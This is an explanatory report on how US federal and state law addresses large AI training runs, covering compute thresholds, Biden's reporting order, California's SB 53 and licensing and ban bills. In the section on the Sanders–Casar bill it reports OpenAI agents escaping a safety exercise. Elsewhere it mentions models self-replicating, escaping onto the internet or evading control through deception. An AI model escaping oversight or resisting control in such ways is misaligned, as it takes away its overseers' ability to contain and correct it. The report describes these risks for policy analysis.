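# US federal and state lawmaking on large-scale AI training, and whether it keeps pace with the technology

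## Large training runs and the ways US law can reach them

Developers train a large AI model by passing large amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical values, called parameters, and adjusting those values until the outputs improve. For the largest models, this computation, called a training run, uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023, the US federal government and several states have tried to attach legal duties to the largest runs. Some laws and bills require developers to report to a government about their models or accidents involving them. Others provide for outside auditors, and a few would prohibit training runs without official approval. Most of these laws and bills use the size of the training run to determine which models they cover, with the threshold set at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

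Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend on practical grounds the choice to set thresholds by the size of a training run rather than by something closer to danger. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before the run starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards. It rises with the cost of the run, so a high threshold spares small firms, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. They don't claim that it measures risk. More computation tends to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but both links are loose. They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Whether 10^26 is still the right threshold is a separate dispute.

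### Counting operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. The laws count the total over the whole run, not the speed of a chip in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

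Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 in the formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, which matter little in big models with ordinary text lengths.

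Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes about six times the product of those numbers, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the 10^26 threshold. If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 30,000 chips deliver 1.2 × 10^19 per second and complete 10^26 operations in about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. Using 60,000 chips shortens the run to 48 days but doesn't change the number of operations counted toward the threshold.

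The assumed speed is realistic for chips of the last few years. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports about 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, 41 percent of what the chip could do in theory. The same document allows a check on the formula. Meta's planning calculation for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.0 × 10^25 for that pair, about 5 percent too high. (Meta settled on 405 billion parameters, and the run stayed well under half the US threshold.)

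An error of 5 percent hardly matters when the threshold is a round power of ten, but other counting choices matter far more. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice and counts only the active parameters. For Trinity Large, a model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, trained on 17 trillion tokens, that yields 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times too large, because the parameters that are inactive for a token do no arithmetic for it.

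It is also unclear where a training run ends. After pre-training, the long first phase, developers adjust the model with smaller curated data sets (fine-tuning) and by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning). Heim and Koessler would not count these later phases. They put fine-tuning at usually around 1 percent of pre-training computation, with 14 percent the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. They also note that many downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator would have to keep measuring. Excluding the later phases was reasonable in 2024, but it remains so only while they use little computation. Heim and Koessler also concede that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

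California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law also covers a developer who has started a run and intends to exceed the compute threshold, so duties can begin before the model exists. Its definition prescribes no method for counting compute, and Heim and Koessler found no standard method in use.

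Governments mostly trust the figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical check on those figures or on whether developers have disclosed every relevant run. It also lists ways around a threshold, including distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

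### Five kinds of duty

The duties a law can impose on the developer of a covered model vary widely in weight. The lightest is a reporting duty, which requires the developer to tell a government something but lets it carry on without waiting for an answer. Under SB 53, a frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can read the report and pass it on, but the report gives the state no power over the model.

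Under a registration requirement, a developer must identify itself and keep its details up to date. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both require large frontier developers to maintain filings with state agencies on their ownership and business information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Registration matters because an agency can't notice that a report is missing if it doesn't know who is training large models.

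The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two House members released in 2026, would require large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. Each developer would hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence. The IVO would see unredacted documents and assess whether the developer obeys the law and whether its precautions are adequate. The first audit would be due within a year of enactment, and later ones every six months. Developers would still not need permission to train models.

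Under a licensing system, a developer may not begin or continue an activity until an authority has approved it. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power this way. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) summarises an article in which Anderljung and colleagues proposed licences for developing or deploying frontier AI systems. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and the authority needs enough expertise to approve or reject a technology that its own makers find hard to predict.

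Emergency suspension is the power to order a developer to halt a training run or withdraw a model immediately, before any dispute over the order is resolved. An injunction is slower because a government lawyer must first argue for it in court. The Great American AI Act would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes no faster power in the bill.

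This ranking reflects how far a government can interfere with the training run itself, not how much compliance costs. A developer might well spend more on thorough audits twice a year than on a licence it obtains once.

### Statutes, orders and rules

The same duty can arrive through four legal channels, and the choice affects how long it takes to come and how long it lasts.

A federal statute must pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. This is usually the slowest channel. Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but the Future of Privacy Forum saw little movement towards enacting them. A statute is also the hardest to undo, because a president cannot repeal or amend one alone.

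By contrast, few enforceable rules govern how a president issues an executive order, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress by one of its research lawyers. By custom a draft goes through the White House budget office, interested agencies and the Justice Department, often in three or more versions, but presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. An order does need a source of power, either the president's own constitutional authority or a delegation from Congress. A later president can generally revoke it with a signature. An order can therefore create a reporting duty quickly, provided that a statute already lets the president demand such reports, but the duty may not outlive the administration.

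An agency can make rules only where Congress has given it the power, and it must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't bind the president directly. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with reasons, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency didn't follow the process properly. Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps. This is why, as the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* explains, how easily a president can reverse a predecessor's policy depends on whether it was an order, a policy statement or a rule. A president can quickly issue an executive order telling an agency to write a rule, but companies have nothing to obey until the rule is final.

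State legislatures have been the most productive source of AI law so far. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024 alone, though most were narrow, covering matters such as sexual deepfakes or political advertising. State legislatures can also retreat quickly. Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and the like, but its legislature postponed the law in August 2025, before it had taken effect.

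### When federal law displaces state law

Congress can override state laws by passing federal ones. This displacement of state law, called preemption, rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where the text of a federal law says which state laws it displaces, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement. Courts may infer it because federal regulation fills the whole field, as in nuclear safety, or because the state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly.

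For AI, the practical question is usually whether a federal law would set a floor or a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a group that works on health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may set stricter pollution standards but not weaker ones. A ceiling bars stricter standards too. If a federal reporting duty were a floor, New York and California could keep enforcing any stricter requirements in their own laws, but a ceiling would override those requirements. Congress can also limit how long a federal law displaces state laws by including a sunset clause, which repeals a provision automatically. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) lists sunset clauses among the less common devices. The Great American AI Act includes one, so its block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models would last three years.

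A president can displace state law by executive order only within limits. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (Better Balance, 2017) explains that agency rules displace state law only under power that Congress has delegated. An executive order must itself be valid before it can displace anything. Congress's power is also limited. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors. They find that Congress has rarely preempted state rules without replacing them with a federal one.

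### The pacing problem and three tests

All four channels take time, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, governments could steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is hard. Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, and his co-authors later wrote about the widening gap between the speed of technology and that of law, known as the pacing problem. In their account, legislatures deadlock and agencies slow down as procedure accumulates. The result is either a rule that fits an earlier version of the technology or no rule.

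Congress has sometimes moved quickly to override a state law. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that barred such state rules and replaced them with a much weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this as a sign that Congress can move fast when a state goes too far. But it helped that experts broadly agreed the food posed no extra risk and that the industry badly wanted a single national rule. Congress was slower on car exhaust. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and Congress authorised federal standards in 1965 but did not override most state rules until 1967. AI developers may want one national rule as much as the food companies did, but there is far less agreement about the risk.

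Speed alone is also a weak measure of whether lawmaking keeps pace, because a law can pass quickly with a definition that already misses its target, or pass late and still fit because its terms are general. Three tests distinguish these cases, and they can be applied to each of the laws and bills on frontier training.

1. How long did it take until duties bound anyone? The lag runs from a measure's first proposal to the day developers had to comply. California's legislature received SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and the governor signed it on September 29. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, which makes 359 days. The starting point is open to argument, since the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a count from there would be longer.

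2. Did the definitions still fit the technology by that day? This covers which models a law catches and which events it obliges developers to report. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training computation at about fourfold a year, so even a one-year lag can leave a fixed number looking quite different from how it looked in the first draft.

3. How quickly can someone revise the rule? Under SB 53 California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the main definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, but a recommendation changes nothing until the legislature acts on it. The Great American AI Act would have a federal official make similar yearly recommendations from 2028, and would also let the Secretary of Commerce write rules on some points, such as when a change to a model is "substantial".

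The third test conflicts with durability. A president can quickly rewrite an executive order to keep up with a new kind of model, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

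## Federal reporting of training runs by executive order

The first US duty to report large training runs came from a president, without any new law from Congress. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report on their largest models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute that lets presidents intervene in industry for national defence.

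### What the order required

The order required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if the version a company sold had safeguards.

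A covered company had to report its current and planned training activities and how it protected them against intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how it protected them. Finally, it had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report test results only if it had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, or self-replication.

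The order also set interim thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because such models are much smaller than general ones.

A separate duty applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 of the H100 chips that Meta used for Llama 3. At the efficiency Meta reported, such a cluster would take about four weeks to perform 10^26 operations, so the government would learn of machines that could produce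 a covered model within a month. (A companion clause told Commerce to propose reporting by US cloud firms on foreign customers who train large models.)

Commerce was to update all these thresholds regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Because no legislature had to vote on a change, they were the easiest of the US thresholds to revise.

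### What companies reported

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the duty. On January 26, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. A few days later, the White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". BIS already surveyed other industries under the same statute, so it could send a questionnaire without first writing a rule, which probably explains the speed.

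The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024) reports that by September Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power. The contents of those responses are not in the public record. The DPA treats such answers as confidential business information, and BIS did not name the respondents when it described the survey.

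In a later letter, SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked BIS to revise parts of the survey. It objected to the focus on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and to questions that it thought overstated the role of outside evaluators. It also expected the list of performance benchmarks and the questions on tests for dangerous capabilities to need frequent updating. So the survey seems to have asked about how companies make safety decisions as well as the size of their training runs.

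### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. On September 11, 2024, more than ten months after the order, BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and any person located in the United States. It would have counted universities and non-profit research groups as companies.

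Each covered party would have to email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. In a notice due on April 15, for example, a developer would list everything planned up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. Once it had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending notices.

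The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order (training activities, model weights and red-team results) and any other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security. The draft added that they "may not be limited to" these topics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought this wording would give BIS very broad and flexible powers to gather information. Bullock also points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that a company that ignored the rule would risk civil and criminal penalties. But the rule would not let BIS stop a training run, whatever the answers revealed.

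The draft specified how to count operations more precisely than the order did. One multiplication followed by one addition would count as two operations, and "training" would include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The draft didn't specify whether a developer should add those later phases to pre-training when checking a model against the threshold. BIS also raised the minimum link speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a fast cluster over several sites. It left biological models to a separate survey.

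BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for filing, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The rule would therefore have been useful mostly as an early warning, because companies would have had to declare larger runs up to six months before starting them.

### What commenters objected to

Most of the industry objections concerned workload and confidentiality. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all respondents, or 333 hours each if there were 15. After surveying its members, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that this was too low, because each report would need engineers, test teams, business forecasters and lawyers. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, would have accepted reports once or twice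 a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The complaint about hours is hard to take very seriously for this group of companies, because 333 hours is about two months of one employee's time, and a company able to afford a run of 10^26 operations could handle several times as much.

The security concern has more substance. The reports would have described unreleased models and the defences around their weights, and BIS proposed to receive the notifications by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately fails if an intruder gets into the inbox. CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether it would. CCIA and SIIA also asked for a consistent way to count compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. CCIA found the meaning of "training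 run" unclear and wanted a list of activities that companies need not report.

Others disputed the rule's design. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, warned that compute thresholds could miss highly capable models while burdening open-source projects. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wanted the rule to go further. Its submission, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a registry to track large collections of chips.

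The companies most likely to be covered raised milder points. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reporting, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardised questions relevant to national security and to restrict what it did with the answers. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting itself.

### Whether a wartime statute can support the duty

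The most basic objection was that the president had no power to impose the duty. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called on BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that the DPA is an emergency statute, that AI is not an emergency, and that the rule would impose indefinite reporting on an industry the government had no clear authority over. Several prominent Republicans had criticized the order itself on similar grounds.

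The history of the relevant provision, section 705, partly supports the critics. The government had mostly used it for one-off studies of industries that matter to defence, including a BIS study of artificial intelligence in 1994. Requiring companies to report on safety tests indefinitely is a different use. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he said that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would be an inappropriate intrusion.

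Bullock's reply rests on the statute's wording. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power "includes" industry studies, which makes them one permitted use among others. The section does not require an emergency or limit collection to a single occasion. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence to include homeland security, energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act well outside arms production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001.

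It is harder to say whether red-team results are relevant enough to the purposes of the Act. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, sensors and security software would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know whether US companies were producing such models and whether the models worked reliably and could withstand hackers. That is close to an ordinary study of industrial capacity. BIS's other argument, that the defence industry must prepare for enemies who use AI to develop weapons, is weaker, because similar reasoning could justify demands for information about almost any dangerous technology. Still, the statute lets the president decide what is necessary, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule him. Bullock seems right that critics could reasonably call this a bad use of the DPA but had a weaker case that it was illegal.

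He also expected no lawsuit, since probably only a company subject to the rule could challenge it, and the leading ones had accepted the principle. Section 705 is a power to collect information, so even if a court had clearly upheld the rule, the section could support a reporting duty but not a requirement to get a licence before training.

### Revocation

In October 2024, Bullock thought BIS would probably adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting clause after 448 days. According to the legal database CounselStack, the revocation was one line in a list of cancelled orders, section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148.

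The comment period on the proposed rule had closed 101 days earlier. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from mid-November, lists the rule as not finalised. There is no sign that BIS ever finalised the rule or formally withdrew it, so the quarterly duty never bound anyone. Commerce got its first answers much sooner than California brought SB 53 into force, but it did not turn its survey into a lasting obligation before the new president took office.

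If BIS had finished the rule, the new administration would normally have needed a second round of notice and comment to repeal it. Of the three sources of authority BIS had cited, only Biden's order was revoked. The DPA and a 2012 order that delegates DPA powers to Commerce remained in force. A later president could order a similar survey without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

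### Voluntary testing and the 2026 order

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the agreements as a framework for NIST to receive major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for public disclosure of the testing, and they did not cover some frontier developers. They dealt with access to models, whereas Biden's executive order had required companies to report training they were still planning.

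In 2026 the Trump administration returned to the subject as a cybersecurity issue. A draft order would reportedly have asked developers to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled the draft on May 21, after the president reportedly worried that it would hold US companies back against Chinese competitors. He signed a softer version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

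The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the classified process to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. The release to partners may come before the public release.

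This order sets no compute threshold. Testing a model's cyber skill measures the danger more directly than counting operations, and it could catch a capable model trained with little compute. But the agency needs a working model to test, so this method can't identify a run before it starts. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't easily check what cutoff the NSA uses. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's also covered biological weapons and loss of human control.

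None of this binds developers. The deadlines apply to agencies, and the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the order as explicitly prohibiting licensing or preclearance requirements. The order's wording is slightly narrower, stating that nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" such a requirement. Officials therefore can't use this order as the basis for a licence, but it wouldn't prevent Congress from creating one. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary.

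The Congressional Research Service says the framework could fall short if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Agencies must also pay for the work from existing budgets. A presidential memorandum of June 5 also directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, but it too created no duty to report training runs.

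However, the administration has not relied on cooperation alone. According to the same analysis, dated July 9, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This intervention was much stronger than anything in the June order, and it concerned a model Anthropic had already trained.

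## Proposals to license or ban frontier training

Biden's order let companies train any model as long as they reported it. Several months earlier, Congress had heard a proposal to require permission for the most powerful models. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. The agency would write safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit compliance. In his written testimony, he suggested licensing or registration for both developing and releasing powerful models. He thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to measure but preferred one based on what a model could do. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified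 beside him, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led that subcommittee. In September 2023 they published a one-page framework for an AI law, which began with a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. It would apply to companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. It would therefore have to show that its procedures were sound, which is easier than showing that a particular model is safe. The framework set no computing threshold and no specific penalty for developing models without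 a licence, and the senators never turned this part into a bill.

### A duty to submit to testing

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a weaker bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over any material the programme needed, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without doing both, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

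Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as prohibiting deployment until a model met safety criteria, but the bill's text contains no such criteria. After the tests, the developer would receive a report on the risks and, if it had cooperated, could release the model whatever the report found. The bill is therefore a reporting duty backed by a ban on deployment, not a licence. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, also noted that it gives the department no formal power to regulate and no new money, but called it a de facto regulatory scheme certain to grow.

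That prediction is fair, because the bill would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days of enactment, including certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had earlier proposed a licence, were now proposing that the government first collect the evidence for one.

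The duty to participate begins early, since the bill defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run." But the bill would not let the department stop the run. It defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a developer could also use a new model internally without deploying it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no further action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, later put a similar Energy Department evaluation programme into a much broader draft AI bill. The section titles in her office's draft match those of S. 2938 almost word for word.

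### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, citing the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise. They introduced the bill in the Senate on September 23 and in the House a day later. It would permanently ban one class of system and pause, and later license, a much larger one.

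The permanent ban would cover artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), this includes any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Companies could not apply for an exception.

The pause would apply to "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. Meta's Llama 3 took well over 10^25 operations to train, and at the speed Meta reported, its run would have passed that number in about 18 days. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Products already on sale could stay on the market, but on a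 literal reading their makers couldn't retrain them even to fix a safety flaw.

The pause would end once a new, cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. That condition has no date attached. The Commerce Department never finished even its quarterly reporting rule, so a pause of several years is easy to imagine. The condition also reverses the usual effect of delay. A president who dislikes a regulatory law can normally weaken it by leaving the agency short of staff, but here that would prolong the pause. (He could instead appoint people who approve everything.)

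After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Each qualifying model would also need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Rules written by the department would largely determine what an applicant has to show. The department could inspect models before release and order a dangerous one disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

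The penalties are severe for technology law. People who recklessly violate certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, in a release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property, and the sponsors also promise a "corporate death penalty". Ganglani (2026), a software engineer, takes this to mean that a court could dissolve the company, in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He also thinks that ordinary researchers could in principle go to prison, but according to Tom's Guide the prison terms apply only to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals.

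Neither version has left committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, wants the party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress. But bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It is also unclear whether most Democrats want to go this far. Earlier that month, a bipartisan group of ten House members asked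 their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### Whether existing systems would fall under the ban

Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. This ability appears to belong to a group of dangerous capabilities, which Ganglani calls "precursor" systems, that the bill would restrict and that is separate from its definition of superintelligence. The difference matters because AI systems already do a good deal of AI research, while few people would claim they outperform humans at most things.

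In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies say humans direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention.

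Whether such systems are precursors depends on which description of the restriction applies. The sponsors' release refers to the capacity for AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". If that means the whole process, no developer has reported such a system. If it means replacing humans in part of the process, Anthropic's figures suggest that existing systems already qualify. Stan notes a third description in the bill's official summary, which lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. A coding agent that edits the software it runs on arguably has that ability today. Ganglani points out that even an automatic search for better training settings, a routine engineering tool, is a weak form of self-improvement. A workable law would need to specify how much of the research an AI may do and how much human supervision is enough. It would also need an outside measurement,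 because Anthropic used its own models to rate its figures, and a company facing prison sentences would have reason to rate them lower.

The main definition has a different weakness, an unclear human benchmark. The first summary of the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued by Sanders and Casar, would have covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Existing models might well have met that test, at least against an average person. The release at the bill's introduction refers to AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains", a much higher bar. But it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field, and AI could pass the first test years before the second. S. 2938 has a narrower definition, which combines human-level performance in most domains with long autonomous operation and the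 potential to modify itself in ways that escape control. Vagueness matters less in that bill because meeting the definition triggers no punishment.

The ban's other criterion, the ability to disempower humanity, is even harder to prove because nobody can run the decisive test. A prosecutor would probably rely on the company's own evaluations, because recklessness normally means knowing about a risk and ignoring it. This gives companies a reason not to test for the most dangerous abilities, unless the department runs the tests itself.

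### Permission to train and permission to release

Several older licensing systems require permission at both stages. A drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it gives a new compound to people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it needs a second approval that is much harder to get. Nuclear plants traditionally needed a permit to build and then a licence to operate. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype, long before the design is certified to carry passengers. Each regulator grants the first permission on limited evidence and learns more before granting the second.

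The Sanders–Casar bill and the proposal in Altman's testimony would control both development and release, while S. 2938 would restrict only release. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would license companies that develop large models, but it would require testing only before deployment, and it doesn't specify whether a company could start training while its application is pending.

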